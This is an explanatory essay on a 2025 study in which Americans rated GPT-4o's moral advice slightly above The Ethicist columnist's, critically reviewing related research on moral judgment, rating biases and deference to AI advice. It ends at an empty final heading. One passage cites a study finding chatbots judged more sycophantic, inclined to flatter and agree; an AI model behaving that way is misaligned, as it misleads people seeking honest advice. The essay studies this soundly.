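# GPT-4o and the Ethicist: the 2025 study of perceived moral expertise

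## Agreement with human moral judgment: the group's earlier work

In 2025 Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray reported in *Scientific Reports* that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times* magazine.

GPT-4o is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. OpenAI released it in 2024 to power its chatbot ChatGPT. The Ethicist is a weekly column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas. When the study first came out as a preprint in 2024, Dillion was a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Gray was her adviser, and Mondal and Tandon worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Scientific American's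 *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Gray, a social psychologist, moved the laboratory to Ohio State University in 2025, according to the Deepest Beliefs Lab's *News* page. Everything here about the 2025 study comes from independent accounts, not from the article itself.

### Three notions and two tests

A result like this can mean several things, so it helps to name them separately. *Moral agreement* is how closely a model's verdicts match a group's average verdicts. *Perceived moral expertise* is the degree to which raters judge a piece of moral advice to be moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. *Moral expertise* is being better at moral questions than most people, whether or not anyone recognises it.

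Suppose an office worker discovers that a colleague pads his expense claims and asks three workmates what to do. Ann just says "report him", as most people in the office would. She has moral agreement, but nobody would go to her for advice. Bill kindly suggests urging the colleague to confess to the manager, and the others think Bill wise, so he has perceived moral expertise. Carla asks why the colleague does it, and learns that the manager refuses to pay overtime and has told staff to recover the money through expenses. Bill's plan would therefore send the colleague to confess to the person who set up the scheme. Carla says to report the manager instead, and she has the actual moral expertise, although the others find her tiresome.

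In the ordinary Turing test, a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*, which restricts the conversation to morality. As Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a machine could fail this test because its answers are noticeably better than a person's, which would allow the judge to identify it. Allen and colleagues therefore added a *comparative moral Turing test*, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral instead of guessing their source. The machine passes if its answers are judged at least as moral as the human's.

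After this repair, the test measures perceived moral expertise, because judges report which answer they find more moral. Whether their verdicts track anything further depends on the judges. Dillion and her co-authors argued in 2025 that AI can pass this comparative version, as The Decoder reported. Their earlier work started from quite different questions.

### Who may decide: Bigman and Gray

In 2018 Gray's laboratory was studying whether people want machines involved in moral decisions. For *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Gray ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read about a life-and-death or other grave decision made by either a human or a computer, then rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that human or computer to make it. For driving decisions, the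 human scored 4.33 and the program 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee of experts scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80.

Bigman and Gray tested whether people object to machines making moral decisions because they expect machines to decide badly, using stories in which the decision turned out well. In one, a doctor or a computer chooses a risky operation that could cure or kill a child facing paralysis, and the child recovers. Participants still found it less acceptable for the computer to make that choice than for the doctor (2.71 against 3.43). A story about a successful drone strike produced the same pattern.

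Bigman and Gray proposed that people think moral decisions require a whole mind, one that can both think and feel, and that machines seem to lack one. Participants rated the parole computer's capacity for feelings such as fear and compassion at 1.20 out of 5. When the researchers adjusted for such ratings, the gap between human and machine shrank by more than half in the parole study and was no longer statistically significant in the surgery studies. These results are decent support for the explanation, but they are correlational, and a direct test supported it less. Giving the medical computer an emotional voice made it seem more able to feel, but participants were hardly more accepting of it making the decision. Bigman and Gray suspect that people also find a feeling machine unnerving.

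The result most relevant to advice comes from a small study near the end. Asked who should decide about the child's operation, 4 of 100 participants chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer. So even in 2018, most people in the sample accepted a machine as a moral adviser, provided that a human made the final decision. None of the nine studies showed participants moral reasoning written by a machine, because machines in 2018 could produce little that was worth showing.

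### The 2023 correlation

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could stand in for the people whom psychologists study. They took 464 short scenarios from five published papers, for which average human ratings already existed. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, rate each one on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers write that they had doubted beforehand that a language model could capture human judgments.

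According to the essay *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, the researchers set aside 16 further scenarios as worked examples, and each prompt contained an instruction, four of these examples drawn at random, and then the new case. Showing the model how people use the scale is reasonable, but it means the 0.95 figure was obtained with some guidance.

A more serious worry is training overlap, the possibility that the model had seen the scenarios or their published ratings during training. To check, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the opening words of a scenario and compared its continuation with the real text. The two differed, so they concluded that the model had not memorised the items. This check catches word-for-word recall but would probably miss the effect of training on many discussions of very similar cases. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) list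 exposure to "identical or highly similar human judgments" as a standing problem for such studies. However, they also found agreement on a new story they wrote about a car crash, which was unlikely to have been in any training set. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver, as the human participants did.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters disagreed on cases where moral intuitions conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. The model also rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues guess that it handled loyalty badly when it conflicted with sportsmanship or avoiding harm. They also suggest that the high correlation may be less impressive than it looks, because moral judgments depend heavily on a few visible features of a story, such as an intentional agent, some damage and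 a vulnerable victim, which a language model may detect easily.

The paper's text was more cautious than its title, and the authors called the finding "just one anecdote". They warned that a model gives something close to the single most common opinion, while a sample of people gives a range. They also warned that it best represents Western English speakers, and that researchers should change their beliefs only slightly based on its data. Gray was blunter about averages in the Axios article *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, telling the reporter that the model is only an AI system and "not the people we are trying to study".

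### Why a high correlation is not agreement

The same Axios article said the responses "correlated 95%" with human ones, which is easy to misread as "agreed 95% of the time". Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It can be high for any rising line, even if the numbers are not equal, as agreement requires.

Say that people on average rate three acts −2, 0 and 2, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4. Both sets average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the paired products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

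r = (8 + 0 + 8) / √(8 × 32) = 16 / 16 = 1.

The correlation is a perfect 1, even though two of the three ratings are wrong by two points. Adding a point to each of the model's ratings would not change the correlation.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) tested versions of GPT-4 on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. For most features, the models had the same preferences as people, but much stronger ones. For example, being human rather than an animal raised the probability of being spared by about 0.6 in people's choices and by more than 0.9 in the models' choices.

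The most direct check on the 2023 result came from Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work had supplied one of its five sets of scenarios. Grizzard's team compared two models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlations were again high, but the model's rating clearly differed from the human one in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, compared with 57 for the human averages. That difference is partly arithmetic, since an average over many people can be any decimal while a single answer tends to be a round number, but this does not explain the gaps in the 52 situations as easily.

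Grizzard tested two models, the version of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 paper and GPT-4o. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's, even though its moral ratings do not closely match people's when measured by the size of the gap between them.

Another criticism concerns what the models were responding to. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a word or two in each of 30 of the 2023 scenarios, which altered the meaning but left the text nearly the same. They collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models on a scale from −4 to 4. The 2023 finding held up on the original wordings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wordings.

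| Change of wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly *neighbor* → an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

On average, the rewording moved human ratings by 2.20 points and those of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, by 0.42. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar text and very little from similar meaning. The instructions told both people and models that odd words were not errors, which weakens the objection that a sensible reader might take "shave" for a misprint of "shame". A better reason for caution is that all four models belong to an earlier generation, so the test provides little evidence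 of how current models would respond to the mosquito example. It does show that the correlation of 0.95, which people still cite, applied to particular models on familiar wordings.

### What the average cannot tell

In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, the philosophers Harding, D'Alessandro and two colleagues (2023) had already made an argument that does not depend on any model's score. They imagine giving a model a new moral story and getting a surprising verdict. People might give the same verdict, or the model might have responded to something irrelevant. Researchers could find out which only by asking people, so the model would not have replaced them. They add that a model's training reflects average opinion over some past period, while moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes toward LGBT issues did in the 2000s. This contradicts little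 of what Dillion and colleagues had claimed, since most of the uses they proposed, such as trying out survey questions, still involve human participants.

The snapshot point also limits what agreement can show about moral expertise. Even if a model matched the average rating on every scenario, reworded or not, training it on the opinions of an earlier decade would have made it reproduce views that many of the same people later gave up. If moral expertise means having more skill than most people, an expert adviser must sometimes disagree with the majority, as Carla did, and an agreement score counts each such disagreement as a mistake. A perfect score could therefore show at most that a model is as good as the average of the crowd.

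That average is least informative on the questions for which people seek advice. If half the raters give an act −3 and the other half give it 3, the average is 0, a judgment that none of them holds. People who write to an advice column tend to ask about such acts, because they have no need to write about easy cases. They also want to know what to do next and why, which a rating doesn't tell them, so a model could place every act correctly on a nine-point scale and still have no useful advice to give.

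## The 2025 study: design, results and the authors' claims

In two experiments for the 2025 study, Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray had people judge a model's reasons and advice instead of its numerical ratings. The fullest independent accounts are The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* and Scientific American's news report. Both describe the 2024 preprint, so some details may have changed before *Scientific Reports* published the article.

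### Explanations by ordinary people

In the first experiment, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments. Other participants had written some of the explanations, and the rest came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the same family as the one in the 2023 paper. The raters did not know that a machine had written any of them. They found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the human ones, and agreed with the model's judgments more often than with other people's.

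It may seem odd that people agreed more with a machine than with each other, but a model with no moral insight could achieve this just by always giving the majority view. Suppose 70% of people think it is wrong to read a partner's messages and 30% think it is acceptable. A model that always answers "wrong" agrees with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. A randomly chosen person agrees with that rater only if both think it wrong or both think it acceptable, and the probability of this is

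0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Dillion and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model's answers are close to the most common opinion, so this effect probably explains some of the result. It may also have raised the other ratings, if readers judge an explanation more correct when they agree with its conclusion.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) summarises the study in a sentence or two, as if GPT-4o had also produced these explanations, and Schröder and colleagues do the same. The Decoder's version is more believable because it names a separate model for each experiment.

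### Advice on fifty dilemmas

The second experiment compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a professional, Appiah, on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. The 900 people who rated the advice were recruited online, and again nobody told them that some of it came from a machine. The column deals mostly with private life. For example, the columns that Meincke and colleagues used in their own experiments include one about infidelity and one about moving someone's unattended beach gear.

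Raters judged GPT-4o's advice to be more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance, where one might expect a philosopher to have the clearest advantage, did not differ significantly. *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, states that raters also found the model more nuanced, but this is probably a mistake. The Decoder reports nuance as the one exception, and the published article's summary, quoted by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) in *Crocodile Tears*, lists the other four qualities but not nuance.

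The margins were small, and the published summary says "slightly more". A small margin can still be statistically significant if there are enough ratings. Say that two advisers score 5.2 and 5.0 on average on a seven-point scale, that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that each adviser receives 900 independent ratings. These are invented numbers, but they show how the calculation goes. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

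1.5 × √(2/900) ≈ 0.07.

The gap of 0.2 is nearly three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the higher-rated adviser would exceed one of the lower-rated adviser only about 54% of the time. A reader who chose an adviser based on such a result would hardly notice the benefit.

The human advice also came from one person, Appiah. Fifty dilemmas are enough to give a fair picture of how these raters judge his column, but they can't show how other ethicists would do.

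Dillion and her co-authors examined the wording for an explanation and found that GPT-4o used more moral language and more positive language than Appiah. According to The Decoder, this could explain some, but not all, of the model's advantage.

This is hard to interpret, because a count of moral words cannot show whether they add substance to the advice or only decorate it. Suppose someone has secretly borrowed money in a sister's name. One adviser writes, "You owe her honesty, and telling her with kindness will honour the trust between you." Another writes, "Tell her today, before the bank does." The first uses far more moral and positive words, but the second is arguably more useful. Yet good moral advice also includes naming obligations that the reader has overlooked, which requires moral words.

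### Recognisable and still preferred

Participants in both experiments could often tell which texts GPT-4o had written, so it did better on the comparative moral Turing test, in which people judge whose answers are better, than on the ordinary test, in which they judge who wrote them. The two results are compatible because a person can recognize a text as machine-written and still prefer it.

People may recognize a machine's writing because it is too good, as Aharoni and colleagues noted, but also because of features unrelated to morality. In *A moral Turing test*, a set of experiments listed among Google DeepMind's publications, participants judged whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were less than 75% accurate. Typos, length, first-person pronouns and words about costs and benefits were among the cues that influenced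 their guesses. If typos make a text look human, a model could do better on the identification test by misspelling a few words, which would not improve its advice. So GPT-4o's failure to pass as human is weak evidence about the quality of its moral reasoning.

The ratings are harder to interpret, though, because the researchers intended them to be blind, and a rater who guesses whether a person or a machine wrote the text is no longer quite blind. In the DeepMind-listed experiments, participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whoever had written them. If Dillion's raters had the same bias, their suspicions would have lowered GPT-4o's scores, and the model's true lead would be somewhat larger than the one reported.

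### Claims and stated limits

According to Scientific American, the authors wrote in the preprint that LLMs "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". They also saw consequences for therapy, legal advice and personal care. Even with the qualifier "in some respects", this is a claim about moral expertise, whereas the experiments measured perceived moral expertise.

The authors noted that all the raters were American, so people elsewhere might judge the same advice differently. The raters also did not know that some of the advice came from an AI, whereas people who ask ChatGPT for help know they are using one. Finally, the authors cited earlier studies in which language models reflected the moral views of non-Western populations less closely than those of Western ones, and in which the models produced prejudiced outputs.

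The accounts conflict on GPT-4o's alignment across cultures. Schröder and colleagues write that it showed high alignment across cultural contexts in the 2025 study. Scientific American quotes the preprint on weaker alignment with non-Western populations, which is better evidence of what the authors thought in 2024. The published article may have added something on the subject. However, the ratings came from one country, so they could not have established agreement across cultures.

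### From "outperforms" to "rivals"

The preprint was titled *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?*, with a subtitle stating that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist at giving moral guidance. In the published title, an AI language model instead "rivals" an expert ethicist in "perceived moral expertise". Zhu and Lazar (2026) follow the published wording closely in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*.

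The first title claims that GPT-4o gives better guidance than Appiah. This could be false even if every rating in the study is accurate, because raters can prefer worse advice. The second title claims only that people perceive the two as having comparable expertise, which the ratings support directly. In the earlier office example, Bill rivals Carla in perceived moral expertise but does not outperform her in providing moral guidance.

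"Rivals" is also weaker than "outperforms" because it would still be true if the scores were equal or GPT-4o's were a little lower. On this point, the published title claims slightly less than the authors found, since GPT-4o was ahead on four qualities.

The 2024 press coverage dealt with the stronger version. The Decoder's headline described one columnist as "human experts" and a set of ratings as better "moral reasoning". Scientific American's headline was more careful, saying that chatbots "seem" as ethical as the columnist. Its report quoted the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who considers the moral reasoning of language models "way better" than the average person's. It also quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubted that quick judgments by online raters should count against Appiah's.

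The Scientific American opinion piece accepted the ratings but argued against acting on them. One of its arguments is that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction, and that a model cannot replace that closeness. This is a good reason to talk to a friend, but it applies to The Ethicist too, because Appiah is a stranger to the people who write in. The piece also makes an argument more specific to the model, citing a 2023 study in which a language model's moral advice changed, and sometimes reversed, from one prompt to the next. People who read that advice tended to follow it but believed it had not swayed them. Ratings of individual answers don't measure this inconsistency, so a model could score well on each dilemma and still be an unreliable adviser.

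Later papers have read the finding in different ways. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, cite it as evidence that people "project moral expertise" onto language models, which leaves open whether the models have that expertise. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to "professional ethicists" in the plural. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, go further and list the study among the evidence that models identify the right moral features when a case presents them clearly. That seems too strong, since raters can approve of advice without checking whether it covers everything that matters.

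### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it with more capable models. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with The Ethicist using a model from 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether the small lead has grown. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) included GPT-5 in a comparison with advice from Reddit, but it is about well-being, not ethics.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, though it resembles the first experiment more than the second. The researchers had six models and 22 lay people respond to 12 vignettes, short written cases from earlier research. They kept the best human response to each vignette, and 590 people then compared responses in pairs on five aspects of moral reasoning. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human responses on four of the five aspects, and no model did significantly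 worse on any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that Anthropic released in 2025, was ahead on only two.

The margins were again modest. GPT-4o's largest lead over the human responses, an estimated 0.33 in log-odds, was in identifying the morally important features of a case. At that margin, the probability that a rater would prefer GPT-4o's response to the human one is 1 / (1 + e^−0.33) ≈ 0.58. Kilov and colleagues call doing better than the general public "a relatively low bar" for expertise. In their second experiment, which mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people.

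Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied live discussion instead of written answers. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Donations did not differ between the groups.

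Researchers who want to repeat the 2025 study would also have to rule out raters using AI to answer. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues warn that a growing share of answers in online surveys comes from AI. They cite one study in which language models were involved in up to 45% of submissions, and another which found that contamination of 3–7% can be enough to distort results. They also note that language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. If enough raters passed the questions to a chatbot, a study of perceived moral expertise would partly measure how one language model rates another's advice. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2025 study.

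## What the ratings respond to: style, source and choice of rater

GPT-4o's advice may have scored higher than Appiah's because it was morally better. But readers might also reward a text for its polish or length, trust it less because a machine wrote it, or like its conclusion. Several research teams have studied these influences, mostly with older OpenAI models.

### Style and length

Aharoni and colleagues compared students' answers with those of GPT-4, the model that preceded GPT-4o. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answer to each. Then 286 American adults read the ten pairs of answers, without knowing that a machine had written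 half of them. For each of ten qualities, they chose one answer or said they had no preference.

Aharoni and colleagues report that participants favoured GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities. The typical participant chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in three more pairs than they chose the student, but as more virtuous in only one more. Ratings for compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly.

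This pattern is roughly what one would expect if readers were partly rewarding educated prose. In the robbery pair, both answers condemn the robber and mention the harm to the victim and the robber's addiction. The student writes that the robber "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 writes of a "violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's wording sounds more learned, but a reader could argue that naming the victim's rights is better moral reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content are hard to separate, because people use word choice to infer what a text means and how good it is.

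GPT-4's answers were also about 25% longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. After revealing that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, the researchers asked participants how the two had differed. About 70% named word choice, and about 70% named length. These replies describe how the answers differed and may not explain why participants had preferred GPT-4's earlier.

In November 2025, the same journal published a reply whose title states its conclusion: *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. The abstract summarises the original experiment but gives no evidence for that conclusion. The original experiment can't show whether it is right, because the answers in each pair differ in both style and content. A direct test would rewrite the students' answers in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's answers in the students' style, then have people rate all the versions.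 The conclusion would be right if the ratings followed the style regardless of who had supplied the reasons.

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues took five questions from each of ten advice columns, including The Ethicist, Dear Abby and Miss Manners. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's. They tended to find GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

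GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words, about twice the columnists' 142. The researchers therefore repeated the survey with about 400 new participants and told GPT-4 to keep within the columnist's length. Its answers now averaged 143 words against 142, and participants still rated them higher on all five measures. So length cannot explain the whole preference, at least for this mixture of questions about ethics, manners and family trouble.

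GPT-4 did well on empathy here but had no advantage on compassion in the experiment with students. This may be because a letter to an advice column invites sympathy in a way that a question about why robbery is wrong does not.

### The closest comparison with Appiah

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch ran the study that most resembles the 2025 comparison. In a pilot in late 2023, they took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style sample. Their raters were 100 people from an online platform, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. None of the participants knew which advice came from GPT-4. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, while others read both pieces of advice on a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

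In the pilot, GPT-4's usefulness ratings were 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which was not a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) ran from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's. The result is therefore compatible with a small lead like the one GPT-4o had in 2025, and it doesn't show that the two were equal.

In the direct choices, GPT-4's advice won 57% of the time. The online participants chose it in 59.6% of cases, the experts in 55.5% and the MBA students in 51.3%, but only the online participants' preference was statistically significant by itself. Just 11 experts made such choices. Meincke and colleagues estimate the experts' preference for GPT-4 at 0.21 in log-odds, with a confidence interval from −0.67 to 1.10. As probabilities, the ends of that interval are

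1 / (1 + e^0.67) ≈ 0.34 and 1 / (1 + e^−1.10) ≈ 0.75.

Experts in general might therefore prefer Appiah's advice about two-thirds of the time, or GPT-4's three-quarters of the time. The 2025 study used only lay raters, the group that most favoured GPT-4 in this pilot. That is a reason to use a larger expert panel, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Even when GPT-4 was prompted to imitate Appiah's style, people chose its advice slightly more often than his, which suggests that style alone does not explain its appeal. But the prompt included only one sample reply, which may not have been enough for GPT-4 to write like Appiah, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that participants judged substance and delivery together.

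The researchers contacted Appiah after the study. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through broad training. Neither is the same as moral skill, and people can agree with a model just because it gives the majority view.

### Training overlap

Meincke and colleagues also object to the 2025 study because GPT-4o's training data covered part of the period in which the columns were published. The data might therefore have included some of the dilemmas along with Appiah's replies, in which case some of the model's advice could be a paraphrase of his.

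If GPT-4o's training data included the Ethicist's columns, the 2025 ratings could still be right about the advice that people read. But they would be a poorer guide to how well GPT-4o would advise on a new dilemma, which is what most people who ask for advice have.

The Wharton researchers avoided the problem by using only columns published after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4's advice did about as well as Appiah's, so a model can evidently get similar ratings without having been trained on the columns. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show whether overlap gave GPT-4o its small lead, because the two studies also differed in the model, the instructions and the qualities that people rated. GPT-4 was probably also trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns, and could have learned from them how he tends to handle a dilemma.

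Dividing the 50 dilemmas from the 2025 study by date would be a simple check. If GPT-4o's lead were just as large on columns published after its training ended, overlap with its training data would not explain the lead.

### What a label changes

Knowing that an adviser is a machine seems to matter a good deal. Most participants in the advice-column surveys preferred GPT-4's answers, but Howe and colleagues found that 77% in one survey and 85% in the other would rather have a human answer a question of their own. Preferring human advice because of its source is called *algorithm aversion*. Bigman and Gray found a similar reluctance to have machines make moral decisions.

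Meincke and colleagues measured this aversion in their main experiment, with the same 20 dilemmas and 642 online participants. Some participants saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose AI in 27.4% of cases. Others read both pieces of advice with the sources shown and chose GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases. The rest read the same advice with the sources hidden and chose GPT-4's in 53.7%.

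Everyone who read the advice also rated its usefulness on a seven-point scale. The researchers' statistical model implies these averages:

| | Sources shown | Sources hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Appiah's advice | 5.18 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4's advice | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah's lead | 0.28 | −0.11 |

With the sources hidden, the gap of 0.11 in GPT-4's favour was not statistically significant. With the sources shown, Appiah led by 0.28. The labels alone therefore moved the gap by

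0.28 − (−0.11) = 0.39 points,

although the texts were identical. GPT-4o's lead in 2025 was also small, so if labels had a similar effect on those raters, telling them the sources could have put Appiah ahead.

Showing the sources raised Appiah's average rating by 0.24 points and lowered GPT-4's by 0.15, a drop that was not significant by itself. So part of what looks like aversion to algorithms may be respect for a human expert. *A moral Turing test* cites a similar result for persuasive writing such as advertisements, where revealing the source narrowed AI's lead without lowering the ratings of the AI's work.

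The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues take it as evidence that aversion fades once people see how good the advice is, but they acknowledge that the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemmas said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while people who read the advice said which piece was more useful. Someone can find a machine's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person, as many participants in the advice-column surveys apparently did. The comparison between shown and hidden sources avoids this problem because the question was the same in both cases. A programming error also prevented the planned attention checks, so the results are probably noisier.

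Some evidence suggests that the content of the advice also mattered. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read the labelled advice chose AI less often than people who had seen no advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and included whether to pay admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah had given clear directions, while GPT-4's advice had been more abstract. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that readers notice when an adviser avoids the question.

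Labels have less effect in some settings. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in Britain advice on six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to someone online for $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed a philosopher with a PhD had written it. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but did not rate the advice as any better. Perhaps labels matter more when people see two side by side, as in the Wharton experiment, than when they see only one.

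The recommendation had a much larger effect. Advice to act generously averaged 79 out of 100 for quality, and advice to act selfishly averaged 39, although the same model wrote both. An adviser could therefore raise their ratings considerably by recommending what readers already approve of. But the gap may also reflect the quality of the advice, since keeping a promise to an uncle may be the better choice.

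### Guessing the source

The Wharton researchers assigned the labels at random, so they can be fairly confident that the labels caused the difference in ratings. *A moral Turing test* showed 153 people answers to moral and practical dilemmas, written by humans and by two models in the GPT-3.5 family. Participants had to guess the source, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Participants agreed less with answers that they attributed to AI, which may reflect suspicion of AI. But they could also have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. There is some evidence for this second explanation in the hardest moral dilemmas, where people tended to believe that the answers they accepted came from humans, even though they agreed more with the models' answers.

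These were "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The preference for the models' answers was significant only for the newer model, which endorsed such sacrifices less often than the human writers did. Most people also reject pushing the person, so participants may have been agreeing with the model's verdict more than admiring its reasoning.

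Typos, length and first-person pronouns influenced people's guesses about who wrote the text, but did not by themselves predict agreement. The researchers infer that such features affect agreement indirectly, by changing those guesses.

### Advice without reasons

If people follow moral advice because of its reasoning, removing the reasons should make it less influential. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on 1,269 people using the bridge dilemma. Each participant read a ChatGPT answer from December 2022 advising for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some participants saw only the recommendation, without the argument. Some were also told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought it right to push the stranger.

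| Supposed adviser | Argument included | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while the argument made no significant difference for either adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any advice as a way out. They counted only participants who could afterwards identify the adviser and the recommendation, so the advice might have had less effect on less attentive people.

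People might think harder about a familiar problem than about whether to push a stranger off a bridge, so Landes and colleagues tested everyday dilemmas with a chatbot that participants could question themselves. In one experiment with 490 people, they made the chatbot either helpful or absurd. When someone asked the absurd version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the absurd version as much less trustworthy, but when it later gave sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people who had used the helpful version.

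In a further experiment with 663 people, the chatbot recommended the selfish option, such as breaking the promise to the uncle, and gave good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones. The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points toward selfishness on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if they notice nothing obviously wrong.

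Participants rated the chatbot highest for quality and trustworthiness when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none, and lowest when its reasons were ridiculous. But they followed a bare recommendation about as readily as a reasoned one, so GPT-4o's higher ratings than Appiah's do not show that people would be more likely to act on its advice.

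## Whether being rated an expert shows moral expertise

To get from the 2025 study to the claim that GPT-4o has an expert's moral skill, one needs two premises:

1. People who did not know who wrote the advice judged GPT-4o's to be at least as good as an ethicist's.
2. Judgments of this kind track how good moral advice really is.

If both premises are true, GPT-4o advises about as well as an ethicist, at least on the sort of problem people send to The Ethicist. The first premise fairly summarizes the ratings. The study did not test the second, so it needs support from elsewhere.

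### Can raters recognise good advice?

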